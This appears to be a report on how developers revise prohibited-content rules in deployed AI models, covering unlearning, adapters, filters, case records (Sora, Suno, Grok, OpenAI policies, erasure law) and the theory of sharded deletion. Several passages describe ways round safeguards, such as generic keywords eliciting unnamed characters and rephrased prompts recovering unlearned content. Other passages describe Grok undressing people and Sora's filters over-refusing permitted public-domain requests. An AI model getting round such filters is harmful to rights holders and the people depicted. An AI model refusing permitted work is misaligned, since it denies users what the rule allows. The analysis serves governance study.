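# Building AI models whose prohibited-content boundaries can be revised after deployment

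## What a content boundary is and five places to put one

A content boundary is the line between what a deployed AI model may and may not produce at a given time. The developer who runs the model sets it, sometimes freely and sometimes with little choice because of a law, a court or a licence. Commonly prohibited content includes weapon-making instructions, private addresses and other companies' cartoon characters. The boundary also changes after release, and each rule change is one revision, which may tighten or loosen it.

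Where a content boundary runs depends on a policy decision as well as on the content itself. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of instructing a model to "forget" bomb-making. Someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or much of ordinary chemistry too, and no training set contains the answer. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptability as a relation between an image and the policy in force. Of the 265 images in its test set, 262 are allowed under one policy and blocked under another. A nude photograph may pass under a medical-education policy and fail under a family one, so a model with a single fixed notion of "unsafe" will get one of those two cases wrong.

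Suppose a company runs an image generator that draws Captain Brindle well. Brindle is a cartoon badger with a yellow raincoat and a brass telescope, and both the character and the animation studio that owns it are invented for this example. At first, any user may ask for a picture of Brindle. Later, the developer has to prohibit these pictures, then allow them under a licence, then prohibit them again when the licence expires. The developer has to change the same boundary three times, and an approach that handles the first change well may handle the third poorly.

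### Inside the model and around it

A generative model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, billions of them in modern models, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how the weights get their values. They start out random. The developer then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the results are from the expected ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Nobody assigns a concept such as "badger" to a particular weight, so nobody can later open the file and delete that concept.

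Pretraining and fine-tuning both change a model's weights. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, and it often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power than any later round. Fine-tuning is shorter and starts from a model that already works, using examples chosen to teach it a task, a style or a habit such as refusing certain requests.

Users reach the weights only through a system, in which other software surrounds the model and controls what goes in and comes out. A system prompt is text that the developer adds to every request, usually hidden from the user. A classifier is a model that doesn't generate images but sorts its input into categories, such as "shows Brindle" and "does not show Brindle".

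### Three removal targets

When a rule tightens, people who agree on it may still disagree about whether to remove an output, a piece of knowledge, or the influence of some training data. Research papers often call removing any of these "unlearning", a habit that Yoon and colleagues want to end. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) likewise finds that researchers define the target differently and accept different evidence of success.

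If the target is an output, users must stop receiving pictures of Brindle, and what remains inside the model does not matter. The law sometimes requires only this. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, recall a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice expected Google to keep certain information out of its search results in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete it from storage. Meeting an output target can leave the knowledge intact, and may even depend on it. As Bogen and colleagues point out, an output filter catches Spiderman only if it has been trained to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains the information that the developer keeps from users. Blocking a character's name is not enough to meet the target. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) found that as few as two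 generic keywords could make an image model draw a famous character the prompt never named.

A knowledge target requires that the model no longer be able to draw Brindle from what its weights contain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible results. At the lowest level, the model merely stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. At higher levels the internal traces grow weaker, and at the highest neither the outputs nor the internals hold anything attributable to the removed data. The survey calls the highest level an open challenge for large language models. Even a developer who reached it might miss the output target, because a user could describe the raincoat and the telescope, or upload a film still, and a generator that can draw badgers would have most of what it needs to draw Brindle. Researchers call this return of forgotten knowledge through the prompt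 "ununlearning".

The third target is the effect that particular files had on the weights. Yoon and colleagues offer a case from mathematics in which a company trains its model on worked solutions taken without permission from another firm's model, and must later undo the effect of that training. The model might then fail or refuse every question in the stolen set and still be better at mathematics in general because it was trained on that set.

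The reverse also happens. The direct way to remove the influence of some files is to train a new model without them, but the new model may still produce what those files depict. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it never had the unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". Bogen and colleagues trace this to licensed personal photographs in which the mouse appears, such as snapshots from Disney World. This training would satisfy a rights holder who wanted its own pictures kept out of the training data, but not one who wanted the model to stop producing the character.

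### Five places for the rule

Removal methods change the model's weights, whereas suppression can act at any stage of generation. The survey *SoK* (2025) lists the input, the model's internal state and the output scores as possible places to intervene. Developers can therefore put a rule in several places, and their choice determines what they must edit when the rule changes.

Retraining puts the rule in the model's own weights. Here it means anything from training again from scratch to a short fine-tuning run, including unlearning runs, which try to make the model behave as if it had never learned the material. For unlearning, the developer typically assembles a forget set (pictures of Brindle, say) and a retain set (other badgers, other raincoats, and whatever else must keep working). The run then changes some or all of the weights. Afterwards the rule exists only as the difference between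 the old weights and the new ones, and is not written as text anywhere.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what the model does while leaving the original weights as they were. The content rule is stored in the adapter, in a separate file, so the developer changes the rule by training a new adapter, attaching it, or removing the old one. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) class swappable adapters as modular, with a base model that the developer can fully restore. This holds only while the developer keeps the adapter separate, because merging it into the base model changes the original weights, as retraining does.

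Activation steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next, and leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to some content or behaviour, then add or subtract it during generation. The rule consists of the stored direction, a strength setting and perhaps a condition for when to apply it, and the developer changes the rule by editing these. The intervention doesn't persist between runs, so the developer has to apply it every time.

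A system-level filter sits outside the generating model and checks prompts, outputs or both. OpenAI describes one for its video generator Sora 2, in which classifiers examine the user's prompt, the frames of the finished video and the transcript of its audio. A filter that is itself a language or vision model is called a guard model. An ordinary classifier stores its rule in its weights, so a new rule requires retraining the classifier, but not the generator. Other filters take the rule from a list of blocked terms or a written policy, which the developer can edit. A filter can also stay in use after the model it was built for is replaced. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, that image generator's core safeguards have the same foundations as version 2.0's, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) traces those to version 1.5.

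Spec-conditioned training puts the rule in a text that accompanies each request, and trains the generating model to obey whatever that text currently requires. Because the rule is in the text rather than the model's weights, developers can change it by editing the text. An ordinary system prompt also supplies rules as text, but it relies on the model's general tendency to follow instructions. Bogen and colleagues consider such prompting imprecise, with no assurance that it works. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a published account of ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which at the time apparently told the model not to name or describe copyrighted characters when it wrote prompts for the image generator DALL·E 3, and to describe a different character instead. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* found that DALL·E 3 could still draw Mario and Batman from descriptive keywords,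 and judged prompt rewriting insufficient on its own.

### Cost, reversibility and auditability

A content boundary takes work at three stages: once during set-up, such as building a classifier or training a model to follow written rules, then with every rule change, and with every user request. Retraining tends to take a lot of work per change but adds none per request. With a filter that applies a written policy, editing a sentence takes almost no work, but the filter must check every picture. The time per check varies widely. In tests by Song and colleagues, their own 7-billion-parameter guard model took about 164 milliseconds per decision, while a smaller general-purpose model that reasoned at length before answering took about 20 seconds. Adapters can also add work to each request. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe a design in which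 a detector decides for each input whether to switch the adapters on, which requires some extra computation and storage.

The kind of reversibility that matters for a moving boundary is developer reversibility, the developer's ability to restore earlier behaviour when a rule loosens or a change proves to be a mistake. If the change is in a detachable module, the developer can take the module off. If it is embedded in the model's layers, Afdideh and colleagues note, the developer has to go back to a full saved copy of the model. That copy lacks every other improvement and rule change made since, and it still contains whatever the developer removed. If the goal was to remove the influence of some data, keeping the copy for later use may defeat the purpose.

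Unwanted recovery, by contrast, is the return of removed material without the developer's approval. Yoon and colleagues list several ways supposedly forgotten content can return: a little further fine-tuning, a rephrased or translated question, or even quantization, the routine rounding of weights that makes a model cheaper to run. In Xu and colleagues' account, a removal request should state which kinds of reintroduction are authorised and which are forbidden. Allowing authorised reintroduction can conflict with preventing unwanted recovery. Anyone who has the files can detach an adapter as easily as the developer can, and a deletion thorough enough to resist recovery leaves the developer with more to rebuild once it obtains a licence.

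Auditability is how well someone can establish which rule was in force at a given time and whether the system followed it. A dated text file records the rule almost perfectly but doesn't show whether the system followed it. Afdideh and colleagues recommend treating maintained system prompts and stored steering directions as version-controlled parts of the system, so that each update counts as a change to it. They also relay a warning about judging changes by how much compute they use. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use a threshold of one third of the original training compute, but activation steering can alter behaviour substantially with almost no compute.

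Tests and logs help check whether the system followed the rule. Song and colleagues made part of this easier by labelling their images in two steps. Annotating models first recorded plain facts about each picture, such as whether it contained a real weapon, and a fixed, executable rule then turned those facts into a verdict. When a verdict changes, one can identify the clause responsible. Tests of the deployed system give weaker assurance. Xu and colleagues stress that passing a test supports a claim of removal only for the routes, conditions and times tested.

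### Captain Brindle's three rule changes

The first change tightens the boundary. The studio objects to the pictures, and the developer agrees to stop providing them. The removal target is an output. No user should receive a picture of Brindle, whether the request gives the name, describes the badger or attaches a film still. The studio doesn't ask for any change to the weights. Users may still get pictures of ordinary badgers, and of anyone else in a yellow raincoat. Blocking those would be over-refusal, which means blocking content that the current rule allows.

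A year later the two companies sign a licence. Paying subscribers may now get pictures of Brindle, though never with alcohol or weapons, and everyone else still may not. Loosening the boundary this way takes more than undoing the earlier change, because the developer has to restore the old ability, at the old quality or better, under a new rule that depends on who is asking. The studio also hands over 200 approved drawings so that the model draws the telescope correctly.

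When the licence lapses, the output target returns to what it was after the first change, but now applies to subscribers too. The contract also requires the developer to remove the influence of the 200 drawings. If the developer fine-tuned the main weights on them, this is the hardest of the three removal targets in the hardest place to achieve it. If the developer used them only to train an adapter, it can delete the adapter and its copies, provided that no other part of the system has learned from the drawings or from pictures the adapter helped to make. The studio may also want proof that the generator stopped on the agreed day, which requires a record of when the rule changed and evidence of what the generator produced afterwards.

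## Case records of boundaries moved by product policies, laws and licences

Between September 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI tightened the rule on other companies' characters in its video generator Sora 2, agreed to loosen it for one studio, and then closed the product. Captain Brindle's developer goes through a similar sequence, except that its licence takes effect.

### Characters and songs under licence

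Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025 with an opt-out rule, which let users generate a studio's characters unless the studio had asked OpenAI to exclude them. According to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*, users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, throwing Pikachus on a grill. On 3 October, Altman announced that rights holders would get finer control, closer to an opt-in rule. Three days later, the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, called on OpenAI to act immediately. By the eighth day, the app was refusing many kinds of prompts. OpenAI had moved the boundary within about a week, under pressure from rights holders and the press but without a court order.

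The limited public evidence about the mechanism suggests that OpenAI blocked outputs. When 404 Media's reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app showed a warning about "similarity to third-party content". This is consistent with the prompt and video classifiers that OpenAI describes for Sora 2. OpenAI did not announce a replacement model or the removal of training data at the time, so the model could presumably still generate Pikachu as well as it could at launch.

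The quick tightening led to over-refusal. The app blocked Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, whose earliest versions are now in the public domain in the United States, as well as Dracula, from an 1897 novel. Refusing Winnie the Pooh is easier to defend than some of the other refusals, because copyright has expired on the bear in A. A. Milne's 1926 book but not on all of Disney's later drawings of him, and a user who types only the name may well get one of the later bears. A filter that matches the name blocks both the old and the later versions. 404 Media gave examples rather than a count, so its report doesn't show what share of permitted requests the app refused.

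In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 of its characters, and let ChatGPT Images draw them too. The agreement covered animated, masked and creature characters with their costumes, props and vehicles, but no actor's likeness or voice. Han Solo was included only in animated or illustrated form. To follow that rule, OpenAI would have had to allow a drawing of Han Solo but refuse a lifelike Harrison Ford in the same costume. Blocking or allowing the character's name could not separate the two cases. Disney expected the first videos in early 2026, once the companies had negotiated definitive agreements and their boards had approved.

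No licensed character seems to have reached the public. On 2 February 2026 Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors in Disney's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the deal covered 30-second videos of about 250 characters, but he still described Sora videos on the streaming service Disney+ as a plan. OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* says the deal was still not final at that point, and 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* reports that Disney never got as far as letting people make anything with its characters. In a letter to shareholders on 6 May, Disney (2026) confirmed that its planned investment in OpenAI would not go ahead. For more than three months, the companies had announced a looser boundary while the product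 apparently stayed as strict as before, so a record of the rule based on press releases would be wrong for that period.

Closing a service stops all its outputs, including those nobody objected to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI discontinues support for Sora, winds down Disney deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to shut both the Sora app and the interface through which outside developers used Sora. Copyright doesn't appear to have been the reason. In Bloomberg's account, OpenAI wanted a simpler range of products, and video generators need far more computing power than its other tools. The Sora research team carried on, simulating the physical world for robotics. Users lost access to the model, but that doesn't mean OpenAI deleted it.

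Suno, which runs a popular music generator, replaced its models after Warner Music Group, Sony and Universal sued it in 2024. Warner settled in November 2025 on the understanding that Suno would release licensed models, which it launched as v6 in September 2026. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company had built v6 from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and Suno's own user data (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*). Suno will retire the older models. The change took about ten months from settlement to launch, compared with roughly a week for Sora's filters.

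It is harder to tell whether v6 is free of the disputed recordings' influence. New weights trained on new data lose the direct effect of the old data, but Brody also said that Suno had carried over technical and preference learnings from its earlier models. The preference learnings are presumably records of which of those models' songs users liked. If the user data includes songs that people made with the earlier models, then v6 has also trained on those models' output. Neither would necessarily breach the deal with Warner, but a label that wanted no trace of its recordings in v6 would have to find out what the user data contains.

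The new models still need a block on outputs. Suno doesn't let users directly prompt for a song that imitates a known artist or an existing song, because a licence to train on music doesn't automatically permit imitating the people who made it. These permissions will keep changing. Suno is adding music from BMG and from artists at the distributors Believe and TuneCore who choose to take part, and it plans products that artists can opt into and be paid for. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his songs on Suno. If artists can join and later leave one at a time, Suno can hardly build a new model for each of them, so it will need to keep the list of permissions somewhere easier to edit than the model.

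New weights didn't end Suno's disputes either. In the weeks before the launch, the music publisher Round Hill sued the company over copyright, and Jason Isbell and other musicians accused it of exploiting their identities without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit.

### OpenAI's changing product policies

A usage policy is a set of rules that a company's customers agree to follow. It restricts people directly and the model only indirectly, if at all. OpenAI published a revision on 21 October 2026, and it took effect 30 days later. The main differences between OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are these:

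| Subject | In force from 29 October 2025 | In force from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that requires a licence | No tailored advice, such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement | No building or offering tools that give *others* such advice without that involvement; no implying that the AI holds credentials |
| Automation without human review | No high-stakes decisions | No high-stakes actions, including transactions and submissions |
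| Uses that need OpenAI's approval | National security and intelligence | Also law enforcement, and services that resell access to the models |
| Abuse of children | Ban on grooming | Ban on grooming, sextortion and any other conduct-based sexual abuse |
| Training other models | No clause | No using OpenAI's models or outputs to help train substitutes for them |
| Exceptions | No general provision | Case by case, for a specific partner, use and set of conditions |

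The clause on training other models is the longest addition, although OpenAI describes it as clarifying an existing restriction. It covers labels, scores and corrections as well as ordinary text. No filter could enforce it by looking at an output alone, because whether the output is allowed depends on what the customer later does with it. The same worked solution may help a student or train a rival's model.

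The clause on licensed advice illustrates why a change in policy text should not be treated as a change in the model. After the October 2025 revision, people speculated that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical information. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied, "Model behavior remains unchanged," according to remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*, a post on a software vendor's blog. By his account, the revision changed the text but not the boundary. The 2026 wording clarifies that the clause applies to those who build tools for others, not to a person asking about their own rash. OpenAI has not said whether the 2026 revision changed the model's behavior.

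These documents are useful to an auditor but incomplete. The changelog lists 14 revisions since February 2021, nine of them before the end of 2022. Some loosened the rules, as in November 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications. Most entries are a sentence or two long. The October 2026 entry and the separate summary in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) both omit the reworded clause on licensed advice, unless "requirements for high-stakes uses" is meant to include it. A reader has to compare the full texts of the two policy versions to find the change.

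On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on the violent content ChatGPT produces. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. Users of every age will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, even if the facts are elsewhere online, but it will still discuss the effects on victims and the warning signs. OpenAI promised to begin the rollout within a few weeks. It presented the change as its own decision and did not cite a court order or a new law.

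The teenage rule depends on OpenAI knowing whether a user is under 18. A separate system estimates this from behaviour and other signals, keeps checking, and can move an account into the teenage version of ChatGPT. However well the weapons rule is written, adults moved by mistake will face over-refusal until they confirm their age with an outside company, Persona, and teenagers mistaken for adults will get answers the rule was meant to withhold. OpenAI has not explained how the model or its filters will recognise practical weapons information.

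A published rule may also fail to work for the people it is meant to cover. Three weeks before the announcement, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported on tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families. The group found that guardrails OpenAI said it had built into the teenage version did not work as promised.

In the same period, OpenAI tried to loosen a rule but did not succeed. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The company planned to launch the option in December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and put it on hold indefinitely in late March. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the option still had no launch date.

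Part of the difficulty was technical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data containing sexual content, the models also described illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which the engineers struggled to filter out. This is an example of poor developer reversibility. The new rule would have allowed only some sexual content, and a model trained simply to avoid the whole subject has not learned to distinguish what is allowed from what is prohibited.

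The age estimate was a problem here too. In internal tests it was wrong for about 10% of users, including both adults taken for minors and minors taken for adults. The share of errors in which minors were taken for adults matters more than the total, because only those errors would have shown explicit material to children.

The delay had causes other than the technology. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), by the news agency AFP, reports that staff questioned whether the option suited the company's mission and that investors thought the reputational risk too high for the likely return. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. For these reasons, the company might have shelved the option even if the models had behaved perfectly.

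### Grok and a boundary that depends on the country

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress people in photographs, including minors. According to TechSpot, the reaction included threats of legal action and bans in some regions, and forced xAI to make changes.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to use Grok's image tools in replies. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not change which pictures they could make. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. X said it would also block users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or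 underwear, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

The editing rule therefore applied everywhere, while the generation rule varied by jurisdiction. Changing a single set of weights that serves every country can't produce that variation unless the model is also told where the user is. A developer could instead use a separate version of the model for each rule, or check the user's location outside the model. X called its measures "technological" and did not explain them. They were incomplete, since Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get sexualised pictures of people they had described as not consenting.

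### New laws on intimate images

Laws on AI-made intimate images often place duties on someone other than the model's developer. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it expressly covers realistic images made with AI. It also gave platforms that host users' content one year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

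Under that process, platforms remove pictures that somebody has already published. A platform can comply fully while the generator that made a picture goes on making others like it. For a company such as X, which ran both the network and the chatbot, preventing the chatbot from making the pictures would reduce removal requests, but the 48-hour duty doesn't require any particular change to a model.

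Section 138 of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act moved the offence to an earlier stage by making it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody publishes it. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, but the section did not come into force until 6 February 2026, after ministers had promised during the Grok scandal to speed it up. Prosecutors could not use the rule between those dates, so a developer that keeps a record of its rules needs both.

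The British offence can make a typed request criminal, but the developer still decides how to respond. The offence also depends on whether the subject consented, which the picture doesn't show, so one of two identical pictures can be lawful and the other unlawful. If a generator cannot verify consent, its developer has to choose between refusing everyone and trusting the user's word. Refusing everyone blocks some lawful pictures, which many developers will accept in order to comply.

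### Erasure requests under data-protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an individual ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Article 17 lists the grounds, such as withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, or data that the organisation no longer needs. It also lists exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. The organisation normally has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the case is complex. Legislators did not write these rules with neural networks in mind, so a model developer has to work out what they apply to.

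Stored text is the simplest part of an erasure request to handle. If the request is valid, the developer searches its training files and conversation logs for the person's data, deletes what it finds, and keeps it out of future training runs. These steps do not change a model that has already learned from the files. The developer can also try to stop the model from producing the information, but this is an output target and may only partly satisfy the request.

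European regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data in the legal sense, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was less permissive that December. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators must assess case by case. On the Board's view, a person's erasure request might therefore apply to the weights, depending on what someone could get the model to reveal. Where a developer processed data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if the circumstances justify it, the whole model.

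In practice, regulators have accepted the erasure of inaccurate information when a developer said that correction was impossible. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. OpenAI restored it on 28 April, after giving people a way to have information erased if they considered it inaccurate. It told the authority that correcting the inaccuracies was technically impossible for the time being. The authority forced OpenAI to add the erasure option, but OpenAI did not have to replace the model to do so.

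A year later, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by also blocking all other information about the person.

Erasure requests also arrive differently from the other changes here. Disney negotiated one agreement for about 250 characters, while individuals send separate requests, each covering a small amount of data and due within about a month. At that rate, even easy changes add up to a lot of work if the developer has to make each one in the weights and then check that nothing else has broken. The methods researchers have tested for removing data from weights come later, with the experiments on retraining.

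### Undisclosed mechanisms and missing cases

Of all these companies, only Suno openly described replacing its models, and it did so while promoting the new ones. The press reported OpenAI's trouble with erotic content, and OpenAI's reply about the date of birth became public through an opponent's complaint. For Sora's characters and Grok's bikinis, outsiders have to infer the mechanism from error messages and the speed of the change. Speed is weak evidence because a company can add a filter, run a short fine-tuning job, or do both within days, without announcing either. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed description of a filter helps people get round it and a description of the training data may help future plaintiffs.

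The timings are similarly weak because they mostly run from one announcement to another, and the Disney agreement shows that an announced permission may never reach a user. They also leave out the work done beforehand. OpenAI could restrict Sora within about a week partly because it already had classifiers, and nobody has published what those cost to build.

The selection of cases is also skewed. Reporters write much more about famous characters, lawsuits and public product failures than about a developer who edits a rule and gets no complaints. OpenAI appears in most of the cases here because it is large and closely watched, so they are weak evidence of how smaller developers manage. These records make rule changes look harder than they are if many successes go unreported, and easier if many failures go unnoticed because nobody tests most products after a change. Counting cases cannot show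 which is true, or whether filters work better than retraining. Comparing the two methods requires making the same change in several ways and measuring the results.

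## What theory says about guaranteed deletion and the cost of repeated changes

Theorists have concentrated on one of the three removal targets, the influence of training data, because it has a natural standard of success: the model the developer would have had without the data. When Captain Brindle's licence lapses, the developer has to meet that standard for the studio's 200 drawings.

### Exact and approximate deletion

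Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so a developer who trains twice on the same files gets two different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires deletion to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data. The resulting weights don't have to match those of one particular retrained model.

Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and F,

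U(A(D), D, F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F).

On the left, the developer trains on everything and then unlearns F, while on the right it trains without F from the start. Retraining from scratch meets this definition automatically. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) use essentially this definition in *Machine Unlearning* and point out that training on the same data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce the same weights.

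The (ε, δ) version allows a small difference between the two distributions. Let X be the model after unlearning and Y the model retrained without F. For every set E of possible models, the guarantee is

e^(−ε) × (Pr[Y in E] − δ) ≤ Pr[X in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y in E] + δ.

E could be all the models that draw Brindle's telescope correctly. If 10% of models retrained without the drawings would do so, then with ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the share among unlearned models must lie between about 6% and 16.5%. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning again. A large ε permits almost anything, so Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that companies always publish both numbers with the promise.

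Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, uses the same kind of inequality to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The limit applies in advance to every record, whether or not anyone asks for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept differential privacy as a substitute for unlearning, because each record can keep a small influence. Removing that influence entirely would require ε = 0, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data.

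### Sharded training

Retraining from scratch after every deletion is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the expense with SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to set it up before any requests arrive:

1. Divide the training data at random into S parts, called shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between the models.
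3. Within each shard, add the data a slice at a time, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To answer a user, run all S models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the shard that holds the record, loads the copy of that shard's model saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains from there. The other models need no retraining because the record was not in their training data. With 20 shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of a full training run, and slicing can reduce that by up to a third on average.

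The saving shrinks when the developer handles several requests in one batch. Suppose that k people each ask for the deletion of one record, and that each record is equally likely to be in any shard. One request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all k requests miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. At least one request therefore hits that shard with probability 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k. Adding this up over all the shards gives the expected number to retrain:

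S[1 − (1 − 1/S)^k].

With 20 shards and 10 requests, 0.95^10 is about 0.60, so the developer can expect to retrain about 8 shards, or 40% of the data. With 60 requests, the developer can expect to retrain about 19 shards, which saves almost no time. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

How much SISA helps also depends on how long the developer can wait to batch requests. For a batch of ten, which would take one full retraining without shards, SISA cuts the work by 60%. If the developer handles the same ten requests one at a time, SISA cuts the work by 95%, from ten full retrainings to half of one. The GDPR's usual one-month deadline leaves some time for batching.

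Real deletion requests aren't random either. If the developer scattered Brindle's 200 drawings over 20 shards, ending the licence would almost certainly affect every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that are likely to be deleted, so a developer could put all 200 drawings in one shard. But then only one of the 20 models would have learned from them, and a majority vote would probably discard what it had learned.

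Each model also learns from less data, which reduces accuracy most on difficult tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the model's five best guesses missed the correct label for an additional 19% of the pictures. On another image task, with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss to under one percentage point, but the fast deletions then cover only the data added afterwards.

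Sharding can still work well for small models. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, a 2026 paper, increasing the number of shards from 5 to 200 on a dataset of forest types cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03 seconds, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%.

Large language models are much harder to shard. The developer would have to store one model per shard, plus the saved copies, and run all the models on every prompt. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) rejects SISA for language models because of these storage and computing demands and because the combined model gets worse as the number of shards grows. *SoK* notes that using fewer shards would reduce storage but make each deletion require more computation. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise considers such approaches rarely practical for modern language models, which would need specialised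 training pipelines. The developer would also have to find the records to delete. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages is probably in every shard, so removing it would probably require retraining the whole set.

### Requests that depend on the model or on each other

SISA's guarantee is exact only if people choose what to delete without regard to how the trained models behave. Many real requests are responses to that behavior. The public figure in noyb's complaint, for instance, was objecting to ChatGPT's answers. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, call such requests adaptive. In their example, Alice tries a new model and sees no reason to ask for deletion, but she asks a few weeks and several updates later, when the model starts repeating her personal information.

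Gupta and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to show how adaptive requests break SISA. Every record in a dataset appears twice. The developer splits the data at random into three shards and trains a model on each that only looks up the records it has seen. A majority vote gets a record right only if its two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. An adversary then asks to delete exactly the records the system gets right. SISA leaves the remaining records where they are, with both copies in the same shard, so the system gets every one of them wrong. Full retraining would reshuffle the records and get about two-thirds of them right. Because the two outcomes are easy to tell apart, the guarantee fails even though the developer followed the procedure correctly.

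In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues repair the guarantee by adding noise to the answers, so that the answers reveal little about which record is in which shard. They concede that the bounds they prove are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. But in their experiments on three image datasets, modest noise during training stopped their attack.

People may also coordinate their deletion requests. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance authors that votes to have all its members' books deleted together. In their image-classification experiments, requests chosen for their effect on the model damaged it more than random requests did. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this damage, because a model retrained without the same records would be just as bad.

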